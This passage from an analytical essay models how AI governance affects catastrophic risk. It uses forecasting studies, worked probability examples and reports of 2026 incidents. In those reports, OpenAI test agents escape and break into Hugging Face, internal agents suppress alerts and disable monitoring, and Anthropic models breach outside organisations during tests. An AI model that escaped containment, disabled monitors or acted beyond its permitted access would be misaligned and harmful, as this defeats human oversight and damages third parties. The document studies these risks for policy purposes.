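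That calculation is probably too hopeful, because safety tests that lowered the fourth probability could raise the fifth, as in the example of clumsy and deceptive AI in the previous section. The technical and human premises also overlap, because the difficulty of building safe systems depends partly on how much research governments and companies fund.

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. He gave only a new total, so it's unclear whether he had become more worried about the technology, the incentives or people's ability to respond. Each of his probabilities averages over good and bad governance rather than assuming a particular policy, so the 5% can't be compared with a figure for business as usual. His list is still useful for seeing where a developer or government could interrupt the sequence, but the numbers are more than four years old.

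### Why the results don't combine

The next table compares the Delphi panel's result for dangerous capabilities with the biological-risk study.

| | Delphi panel | Biological-risk study |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths |
| Period | Five years to 2030 | One year, 2028 |
| Risk without the measures | 21.5% | 1.5% |
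| Risk with the measures | 12% | 0.4% |
| Share removed | 44% | 73% |
| Measures | Whatever each expert considered pragmatic | Safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA and RNA orders |
| AI's abilities | Left to each expert | The same with and without the measures |
| Figure reported | Mean | Median |

The human response that Ord expects halves his estimate, and Gan's common limit removes 37%. Reductions between 37% and 73% may seem to show that good governance cuts the risk roughly in half.

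Converting the annual epidemic risks to five-year risks hardly changes the share of risk removed. If the risk stayed the same each year, 1.5% a year would become 7.3% over five years, and 0.4% would become 2.0%.

Means and medians are harder to reconcile. If nine experts say 10% and one says 70%, the mean is 16% and the median is 10%. A few very worried people can therefore raise the Delphi means more than the biological medians. Someone with every individual answer could recalculate one set of figures using the other's type of average.

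Recalculation can't make these numbers comparable, because each study compares different scenarios. The biological study compares two specific safeguards with their absence. The Delphi study compares an unspecified moderate effort with no new effort. Ord compares neglect with the response he expects, not the best possible one. Gan compares a race with a rule that every company obeys. The size of the reduction depends on the scenarios compared, so a result of 73% in one study and 44% in another could just mean that the biologists had a stronger policy in mind, not that biological risk is easier to govern.

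None of the studies measures the effect of the best feasible governance on the whole risk from AI. The Delphi study comes closest in breadth. It gives the probability of catastrophe in each of two scenarios, but calculating the total risk also requires the probability that governments and companies will make the effort to put pragmatic mitigations in place. If that probability were 30%, and the two scenarios were the only possibilities, the panel's total for dangerous capabilities would be 0.3 × 12% + 0.7 × 21.5%, or about 18.7%. If it were 70%, the total would be about 14.9%.

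## Whether a failure to govern can be given a probability

The 30% and 70% chances that governments and companies would make a serious effort were only examples. Some philosophers hold that a government deciding what to do can't rationally assign a probability to its own decision. An outsider can assign one, but publishing it may change what the government does. Critics of AI forecasting also doubt that anyone has a sound method for producing such numbers.

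### Predicting one's own decision

Suppose a minister is deciding whether to introduce a bill that would require AI companies to get a licence for their most powerful models. A journalist thinks there is a 30% chance that she will. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argue that the minister herself should assign no probability to it while she is still deciding. Spohn's main reason is that the number would be useless to her. She needs to know what would follow from each option and how much she wants those consequences, and the chance that she will pick an option doesn't help her work out either.

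Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds an argument about betting. Many theorists measure someone's probability for an event by the most she would pay for a bet on it, so a person who would pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains thinks rain is 70% likely. Suppose the minister prefers to introduce the bill, and someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she does. She can profit at any price below $100 by buying the bet and then introducing the bill, so by this measure she is certain to introduce it. But if she is certain, she no longer regards dropping the bill as a possibility and has nothing left to decide.

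Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that it is a mistake to equate probabilities with betting rates. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he would lie awake worrying about it. The bet would interfere with the event, as the minister's does. Hájek also thinks that people usually have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do, because they can tell which way they are leaning. And a ban on self-prediction would also rule out predictions about things that depend on one's choices. If he knows that his wife will worry if and only if he takes his holiday in Iraq, the ban would stop him from assigning a probability to her worrying until he has chosen where to go.

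Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, objects that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a core of the thesis and attribute some of the disagreement to terminology.

Risk analysts don't have to settle whether people can predict their own acts while deliberating about them. Levi accepts that people can do so when they aren't deliberating, and his thesis leaves outsiders free to predict anyone. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (Askell 2019) considers whether free choice might limit what even an outsider who knows everything about a person can predict, but a forecaster who says 30% isn't claiming to know what the person will do. The journalist's estimate is therefore legitimate. A report for the minister should instead show her the risk with licences and the risk without them.

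A forecast chance of catastrophe can be low because forecasters expect governments to prevent it. A reader's comment on AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone were sure that governments would deflect it, the forecast chance of an impact would be about 0%, but it would be absurd to cancel the mission because of that forecast. A comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* makes a similar point about AI, that optimistic forecasters may be counting on regulation, so their optimism is no argument against regulating.

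The reader who used the asteroid example doubts that AI has a clean "no mitigation" baseline, since companies make their systems more controllable anyway to sell them. Comparing two specific options avoids the problem, because both can include some mitigation.

The minister still needs probabilities for what other people will do. In the next example, which uses invented numbers, the risk also depends on whether other countries require licences.

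| The minister's country | Chance that others require licences | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires licences | 60% | 6% | 12% | 8.4% |
| Doesn't | 10% | 14% | 20% | 19.4% |

She needs the last column, which can be calculated without assigning a probability to her own country's decision. An outsider who gives her country a 25% chance of requiring licences would put the total at about 17%. That estimate could help an insurer or a neighbouring state, but not a government choosing between 8.4% and 19.4%.

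A government is also made up of many people acting over many years. The minister controls whether she introduces the bill, but not how parliament votes or whether her successor enforces the law, so she can reasonably estimate the chance that the bill passes and the chance that the law is enforced.

### Warnings that change the outcome

In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Researchers met in Vienna to mark the day, and Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports that they discussed whether warnings of catastrophe help prevent it or make matters worse.

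Publishing a forecast of governance failure could change the chance of failure. Suppose there is an 80% chance that parliament will fail to pass an AI law this year. If a forecasting group published any figure above 50%, members would be embarrassed into acting and the chance would drop to 30%. If it published a lower figure, the chance would stay at 80%, so no figure it could publish would be right.

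Real reactions are probably more gradual. If the chance of failure fell steadily from 80% after a forecast of 0% to 30% after a forecast of 100%, the chance after a forecast of $p$ would be $0.8-0.5p$. The only accurate forecast would then be 53%, though nobody knows the size of the reaction well enough to calculate it.

A warning can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose campaigners give up if the forecast is above 50%, which raises the chance of failure to 90%, but keep working if it is lower, which reduces the chance to 20%. Either 90% or 20% would then be accurate if published. Fudenberg and Koh's race has the same structure at intermediate risk, where each firm holds back only if it expects its rival to do so. A forecaster in this position helps decide the outcome, so publishing 90% could do harm even if the forecast proved accurate.

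A self-defeating warning, one that leads people to prevent what it predicts, is hard to judge afterwards. Suppose a group warns that the risk of catastrophe over the next ten years is 20% without a licensing law and 5% with one, and a critic thinks it is 5% either way. Parliament passes the law, and there is no catastrophe. Both sides gave that outcome a 95% chance if the law passed, so it favours neither. If parliament had done nothing, ten years without a catastrophe would still have been only weak evidence against the warning. The group would have given that outcome an 80% chance and the critic 95%, so someone who began with even odds on who was right would still give the group a 46% chance of being right.

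The group can't claim the quiet decade as a success either. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a story about King Louis XI of France, who planned to execute his astrologer but first asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer said he would die three days before the king, so the king let him live. His survival showed only that the king believed him. To show that a warning about AI had worked, the group would need evidence that legislators acted on it and that the law stopped something dangerous, such as a model that inspectors refused to license and that later tests proved unsafe.

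A published estimate of AI risk can change that risk by changing what governments do. Publishing a separate estimate for each policy reduces this problem, because a warning is more likely to change which policy a government adopts than how dangerous each policy is. But a frightened parliament may still pass a worse law than the one the forecasters had in mind. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) uses the term "response risk" for the danger that research on existential risk leads to responses that do more harm than good.

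### Numbers without a validated method

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the numbers themselves. In 2024 they published the essay that drew the reader's comment about asteroids, and they reposted it in 2026 because public debate had taken up "p(doom)", shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic of such a number, and that none works for AI.

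- *Past cases.* Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Nothing similar exists for human extinction through AI, and neither animal extinctions nor the industrial revolution can show how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent system.
- *Theory.* Astronomers can estimate the frequency of huge asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, and physics indicates how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. AI risk depends on technological progress and governance, for which there is no comparable theory.
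- *Judgement.* Forecasters are left with guesses, which vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

Theory can sometimes be enough to estimate the probability of an event with no precedent. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, as Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts. But there is no equation for predicting whether a regulator will enforce a rule.

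Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record does not necessarily make up for a missing explanation, because skill in one subject may not carry over to another. They say nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land. They add that scoring rules barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate tiny risks. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts to make it 95% certain that the first would score better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

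Those totals depend heavily on the set-up, in which the two answer different questions and only one question in a hundred is about an event rarer than 1%. If both answered the same questions, all about such rare events, a rough calculation suggests that one or two thousand questions would be enough. Only about 300 would be needed to expose someone who says 1% for things that practically never happen, because if 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, there would be just a 5% chance that none occurred. The statistical obstacle is therefore smaller than the essay suggests. But finding even 300 questions that resemble an AI catastrophe is much harder, so the point about election forecasters and aliens still holds.

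Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to join the field. Aryeh Englander replies in a comment on AI Snake Oil that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's claim that restricting AI would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that those who want restrictions have to make the case for them, because a democratic government should be able to justify its policies to the people they burden. That is a reasonable political principle, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

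According to the new introduction, forecasts of existential risk from AI do not come from "a validated model or method". But Narayanan and Kapoor think putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panels.

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal (November 2026) comes to the subject from environmental debates, where its authors have long been sceptical of claims that technology will bring disaster. They want analysts to examine the pathways to catastrophe, and the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking numbers. They also object to using extinction as the standard, citing a RAND study that ruled out nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few warheads, although such a war could still kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. They claim no expertise in AI, so their doubts about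 what AI systems can do deserve less weight than their advice about method. That advice favours models that break a catastrophe into steps, since critics can dispute each step separately.

### Forecasts that can be scored

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way of holding people to account. That works best for events that will either happen soon or not at all. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast harms from AI that range from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of humanity. Observers can check the forecasts of smaller harms, which may reveal something about the reliability of the forecasts of larger ones.

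Forecasting from past cases works better for governance than for extinction. Parliaments pass and reject bills every year, regulators collect fines or fail to, and treaties come into force or stall, so forecasters have a record to learn from. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, panellists estimated when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Narayanan and Kapoor's critique therefore applies more strongly to estimates of how likely catastrophe would be if governance were bad than to estimates of how likely governance is to be bad.

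The Brier score, a common way to score such a forecast, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025, so the superforecasters scored about 0.95 and the experts about 0.84. One question isn't enough to show which group forecasts better. A series of questions could show that, and also whether a group tends to expect too little of AI or too much of governments.

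Conditional forecasts are harder to score because only one of the conditions comes true. A forecaster might predict ten serious incidents next year if a licensing law passes and twenty if it doesn't. If the law passes, only the first prediction can be scored. Her record on the conditions that do come true, over many laws and countries, would still be some evidence about the accuracy of her unscored forecasts, but it would not prove that the laws caused the difference in incidents.

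### Agreeing on the facts but not on the failure

A question about governance failure also needs a standard for what governments could have done. Suppose three analysts agree that the risk is 20% if governments do nothing, and agree on the two middle columns of the next table. All the numbers are invented.

| The most that the analyst thinks feasible | Chance that governments don't do it | Risk if they do | Share of the 20% due to failure |
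|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 30% | 16% | 20% |
| Licences for powerful models | 80% | 8% | 60% |
| A worldwide halt to development | 99% | 2% | 90% |

The analysts would put the probability of governance failure at 30%, 80% and 99%. If governments did nothing, the analysts would attribute a fifth, three-fifths and nine-tenths of the risk to that failure. Better forecasting wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree on what governments will do and what would follow. An analyst can avoid much of the confusion by publishing all three rows and saying which one she counts as feasible.

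The word "failure" causes similar problems in definitions of catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that under Bostrom's early definition, it is an existential catastrophe if humanity never reaches technological maturity. Technological maturity is roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be a catastrophe, which many people would find hard to accept.

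Judgements about feasibility deserve the most suspicion when they come from the government that has to make the decision. A minister who says AI licensing isn't feasible because parliament would reject it may be right, and an outside forecaster can check her claim. But she may mean only that she isn't going to propose it, in which case she is using a prediction of her own decision to excuse that decision.

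## How governance and risk change each other over time

Most of the estimates so far hold the quality of governance fixed for the whole period. The Delphi panel, for example, compared five years of business as usual with five years of pragmatic mitigations. These estimates leave out the ways governments and companies change course during that time, often because of AI. An accident can frighten them into adopting better rules, but AI can also leave them less able to make or enforce rules.

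### Ten years with a chance to learn

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 2% while governance is failing and 0.5% while it is adequate, and that it is failing now. If nobody learns anything and governance keeps failing, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is $1-0.98^{10}$, or 18.3%.

Now suppose that each year also brings a 30% chance of a visible incident, which makes governance adequate from the next year on. Let $F_t$ be the probability that $t$ years have passed without a catastrophe and governance is still failing, and $A_t$ the probability that they have passed without one and governance is adequate. Then

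$$F_{t+1}=0.98\times 0.7\,F_t,\qquad A_{t+1}=0.98\times 0.3\,F_t+0.995\,A_t,$$

starting from $F_0=1$ and $A_0=0$. After ten years $F$ is 2.3% and $A$ is 88.3%, which leaves a 9.4% chance of catastrophe. Learning has removed almost half of the risk. But if governance had been adequate from the start, the risk would have been only 4.9%, so waiting for an incident still costs 4.5 percentage points.

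Reforms don't always last, as the short-lived unity over Covid suggests. If adequate governance has a 20% chance each year of failing again from the next year, the equations become

$$F_{t+1}=0.686\,F_t+0.199\,A_t,\qquad A_{t+1}=0.294\,F_t+0.796\,A_t,$$

and the ten-year risk rises to 12.1%.

| What happens to governance | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|
| It never improves | 18.3% |
| It improves after an incident and stays adequate | 9.4% |
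| The same, with a 10% yearly chance of relapse | 10.9% |
| The same, with a 20% yearly chance of relapse | 12.1% |
| The same, with a 50% yearly chance of relapse | 14.1% |
| It is adequate from the start | 4.9% |

Relapse into inadequate governance matters more over longer periods. Without it, the yearly risk falls towards 0.5%. With a 20% chance of relapse, governance ends up adequate about 60% of the time, and the yearly risk settles near 1.1%.

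The 30% is the probability that a serious incident happens, people outside the company hear about it, and somebody responds effectively. Probabilities of 90%, 50% and 67% for these steps would give 30%. If secrecy halved the chance that outsiders hear about the incident, the 30% would become 15%, and the ten-year risk would be 12.2% even without relapse. In this example, hiding incidents raises the risk about as much as a one-in-five yearly chance of abandoning the reforms.

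### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's investigators traced about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, and the company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

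OpenAI failed in its duty of supervision. It has monitors that look for behaviour its staff did not intend, but it wasn't running them on this test, as it acknowledged in a post reproduced in RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*. The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. No court has tested that allegation.

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. It called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments and more monitoring.

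Those promises were next tested on 20 September, when another agent escaped during a training run. This time a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later. California alleges that the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has also built a central switch that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

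OpenAI learned from these incidents. In July an outsider had to tell the company what its agents had done, but in September it found out for itself in 15 minutes. The September incident exposed a different weakness, the delay between an alarm and a shutdown, and OpenAI worked on that too. These two rounds of improvement came within a few months, faster than in the example above, but each fixed one safeguard at one company and did not make governance adequate as a whole.

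OpenAI also replayed the July agents' activity with its new monitors switched on, and the monitors raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the company already knew what those agents had done, and future agents may behave differently. Outside analysts from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the safeguards and found several vulnerabilities. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal use of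 its models with access to tools.

### Anthropic's tests and the incidents that stayed private

Anthropic failed in its duty to set up tests so that they could not affect anyone outside. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company disclosed the problem on 30 July. Three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, about three months before the public learned of it. Hugging Face had made its own disclosure two weeks before Anthropic's, which may have prompted Anthropic to look, but the timing alone isn't enough to establish that.

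In November Anthropic said it had tightened its evaluation rules and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). At the end of the month, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in the first stage of training the company's next flagship model. He said no safety incident had caused the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to working on safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were following.

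If Amodei's explanation is right, a company can become more cautious without a new accident, a possibility left out of the ten-year example. The delay is limited because smaller-scale research continues, but Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

AI companies have a separate duty to disclose incidents promptly and completely. California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 losses of control but had publicly reported only 27 by the time of the lawsuit. A loss of control isn't necessarily a successful attack, as IBTimes UK cautions. The state's examples include incidents at Australian government websites and attacks on foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. Patients can't inspect such a database, so they depend on the AI company to tell the government about an attack and on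 the government to tell them.

The 53 or more unreported incidents probably did little to delay public alarm, since people already knew of several alarming cases. The failure to report them matters more for diagnosis, because a regulator who sees only a third of the cases, all selected by a company, can't tell which safeguards tend to fail together or whether losses of control are becoming more common.

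Even a complete list would not show how probable a catastrophe is. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is close to zero, even though his company was the victim in July. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that his estimate is a personal judgement and that measuring containment failures doesn't give a rate for future catastrophes. The same caution applies to the 2% and 0.5% in the example.

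### What governments and outside assessors did

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. It seeks a court order to change the company's practices and civil penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations very differently, and an order to change how the company tests its models would probably matter far more than the fine.

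OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state had singled out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That reply doesn't address the claim that OpenAI supervised its own tests badly, though it may be a good argument for rules that bind the whole industry.

The state based its case on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which is specific to AI. Its AI law, SB 53, predates the 2026 incidents, so it can't have been a response to them.

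The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September is voluntary, but it seems to have had some effect. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and described this as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. One of them, Apollo Research, will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to check whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable.

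The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they are getting less access than chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. Altman promised access equal to an employee's, but the assessors will see only what each evaluation needs. This could be the beginning of a relapse, in which a strong promise made soon after a scare becomes a weaker practice two months later, or it could be a pilot that OpenAI later expands.

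In June the US government imposed restrictions that led Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Fable and Mythos. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* traces the decision to a warning from Amazon that someone could get around Fable's safeguards. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later, and Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, is sarcastic about how quickly the supposedly dangerous model came back. But lifting the restrictions was a governance failure only if the danger remained, and the government acted properly if Anthropic had fixed the weakness.

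OpenAI's latest release is just as hard to interpret. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a week before staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said some unreleased models were harder to control in internal tests. GPT-6.2 Astra was not one of those models, and OpenAI had earlier postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria.

By early December, companies had changed their practices several times, but still largely voluntarily. Amodei himself wrote on 30 November that voluntary measures were insufficient and that only a law could ensure wide compliance. He proposed mandatory testing and audits, and a regulator with the power to block dangerous releases. In the ten-year example's terms, 2026 had many visible incidents, but they have not yet clearly moved governance from failing to adequate. The step from an incident to an effective response may be the weakest of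 the three.

### How AI can weaken governance

AI can also make governments worse at governing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes an extreme version. States need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, which gives citizens some influence over their governments. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the revenue, a government could neglect its citizens with little consequence for itself. People could lose control this way without any AI seizing power, because each step would look like an ordinary decision to use a cheaper or better system.

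California offers a mild early test of part of this argument. AI companies there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The money has helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, which gives the state a reason not to upset the industry. Its attorney general sued OpenAI anyway. One lawsuit can't show that the pressure has no effect, though, because the public doesn't see the cases a state decides not to bring.

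In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) raises a similar concern from cautious assumptions. He assumes that no single group or AI system dominates the world and that change is slow enough for people to follow. Even then, AI could cause many separate harms, including job losses, disinformation, cyberattacks and easier access to weapons. He mainly argues that these harms do more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. For example, false stories about who is to blame for unemployment could keep a parliament from agreeing on how to help the unemployed. The longer people went without help, the more readily they might believe the stories.

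Bales argues only that this route to catastrophe is plausible enough to study. He sets aside the ways AI could help, such as detecting disinformation, and notes that up to early 2025 disinformation campaigns had plausibly done little to change election outcomes. Kilian (2024) also warns that unchecked AI development could destabilise trust and erode people's ability to make their own decisions, and recommends building institutions that can adapt.

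The learning example, in which every incident is a lesson, is especially hard to reconcile with Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which small disruptions add up to a collapse. On her view, an incident can also be part of the damage if it leaves the public less willing to trust the institutions that have to respond. A series of harms might never include one large enough to prompt reform. Kasirzadeh suggests setting critical thresholds for accumulated social risks, based on past trends, expert judgement and continuous monitoring. A government could then act when the total crosses a threshold, even if no single incident had been alarming.

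Governments would need considerable capacity to do that. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says that in AI emergencies the US government needs to be able to know what is happening, change policy quickly and respond to incidents. In a report on a 2025 meeting in Athens, The Future Society (2026) concluded that authorities detect incidents too late, that their capacity to respond "exists on paper only" and that they largely lack the means of enforcement. The report predates the July attack, so it doesn't show whether governments have improved since. California's experience suggests that gathering information is still difficult. The attorney general complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted communications, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

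Standards can also weaken while the institutions that apply them stay in place. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an AI arms race has weakened the risk thresholds for military systems, including long-established engineering principles under which many AI systems would count as unsafe. An auditor who applied the new thresholds might rate governance as adequate only because the standard had dropped.

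The ten-year example can include weakening institutions by letting the chance of learning decline. If that chance starts at 30% and falls by three percentage points a year, and the yearly chance of relapse is 20%, the ten-year risk rises only slightly, from 12.1% to 13.3%. But most of the extra danger comes after the forecast ends, because at the start of the tenth year governance is failing in 64% of the cases without a catastrophe so far, compared with 40% if the chance of learning stays the same.

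### Whether to wait for a warning

Some people in the industry expect governments to act only after a disaster. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Gilman that an unnamed AI chief executive thinks governments won't step in until there is a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and considers that the best case. In the worse case, governments wouldn't act until something larger and irreversible happened. Russell estimates that Chernobyl killed about 4,000 people and cost about a trillion dollars in today's money.

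This is second-hand evidence about one executive's opinion. The prediction may be correct, but relying on it would be a poor plan. In the ten-year example, a warning usually comes before a catastrophe only because the example assumes that visible incidents are much more common. If governance kept failing until one or the other happened, there would be a 6% chance that the catastrophe came first. If the chance of a visible incident that led to reform were only 5% a year, that figure would rise to 29%, and the ten-year risk would be 15.7%.

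Some dangers may give little warning. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), researchers who study loss of control say it would probably not be a sudden event with obvious warning signs. If it happened gradually, people might get used to each small loss of control and notice too late to reverse the process.

A warning about one danger may also do nothing to reduce another. An attack by AI agents on a company can lead to better monitoring of tests, which wouldn't stop a terrorist from misusing a model that anyone can download. If reform after an incident dealt with just half of the problem, and so lowered the yearly risk only to 1.25% instead of 0.5%, the ten-year risk would be 14.0% instead of 9.4%.

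In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" of a major AI-enabled terrorist attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. The team defined a major attack using the casualty and damage thresholds in California's SB 53.

Stephen Casper, one of its authors, discusses the paper in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. He expects such an attack to involve either a poorly protected model that its developer still controls or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Developers who control access can combine several layers of protection, which he thinks makes consistent misuse hard. Open models are much harder to protect, and he says they reliably stay only about six months behind the best closed ones.

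Casper thinks a major incident will eventually happen, and that the risk will be credible within months or a year or two, if it isn't already. He also says it's hard to say how far off any particular kind of attack is. In December, Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* described how terrorist groups had used AI, though none of these uses had yet reached the scale of a catastrophic mass-casualty attack.

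For open models, even a small disaster may be partly irreversible. A developer can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. After an attack with an open model, a government could restrict later models, but the one used in the attack would stay in circulation. The yearly risk would then fall more slowly than in the example, where it drops as soon as governance improves.

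The Belfer team aimed to help prevent the first major attack and, if that failed, to speed up an informed discussion so that a second or third wouldn't follow. But in an article on AI and terrorism, Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major attack would make "unpredictable, heavy-handed regulations" more likely, including mandatory surveillance. A parliament that had worked through the scenario beforehand would be better able to choose measures that fit the attack.

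Governments can also learn from incidents that haven't happened. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a method for estimating catastrophic AI risk before any disaster occurs. In an article for AI Frontiers (2026), Carpenter points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An opinion piece in the Oman Observer, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, calls for a weekly council of AI companies and US security officials to review near misses and new capabilities, and to force decisions even when information is incomplete. Such a council would give officials a regular occasion to act on incidents like the September escape, which did far less harm than a Chernobyl-scale disaster.

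## How the risks combine and what better governance would remove

A regulator with competent staff and real powers could reduce both the danger from AI agents inside a company and the danger from a terrorist who has downloaded a model, whereas better monitoring of the agents does nothing to stop the terrorist. To estimate how much risk better governance would remove, an analyst therefore has to put several pathways to catastrophe into one calculation and include the effect of governance on each. Seven invented numbers are enough to show how this works.

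### Three pathways and two governance states

Suppose there are three ways for AI to cause a global catastrophe in the next 20 years. People could misuse it, for instance to make a biological weapon. Developers could lose control of it. Or AI could start or escalate a war between states. Suppose also that governance has a 40% chance of being adequate for the whole period and a 60% chance of failing throughout.

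| Pathway | Risk if governance is adequate | Risk if governance is failing | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1% | 5% | 3.4% |
| Loss of control | 2% | 10% | 6.8% |
| AI-driven conflict | 1% | 4% | 2.8% |
| At least one of the three | 3.95% | 17.92% | 12.33% |

Within each governance state the pathways are independent, so the chance of avoiding all three is the product of the chances of avoiding each one:

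$$P(C\mid A)=1-0.99\times0.98\times0.99=3.95\%,$$

$$P(C\mid F)=1-0.95\times0.90\times0.96=17.92\%.$$

The total is 0.4 × 3.95% + 0.6 × 17.92%, or 12.33%.

An analyst who did not consider governance would have only the three averages. If she treated the risks as independent, she would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.966 × 0.932 × 0.972, or 12.49%, which is almost the same as the correct figure. Her estimate for two or more catastrophes would be less accurate, at 0.50% instead of 0.66%.

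Both errors arise because the pathways share the same state of governance. This makes catastrophes cluster, so that several are more likely to occur where governance fails and there is a higher chance of none where it works. In the earlier example of a company under budget pressure, a common cause raised the risk considerably because a catastrophe required both safeguards to fail. Here any one pathway is enough, so clustering slightly lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe but raises the chance of several. The higher chance of several could matter more than its size suggests, because a country at war is less able to deal with an engineered epidemic.

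More importantly for this section, the calculation behind the 12.49% figure doesn't include governance, so nobody can use it to work out what better governance would do.

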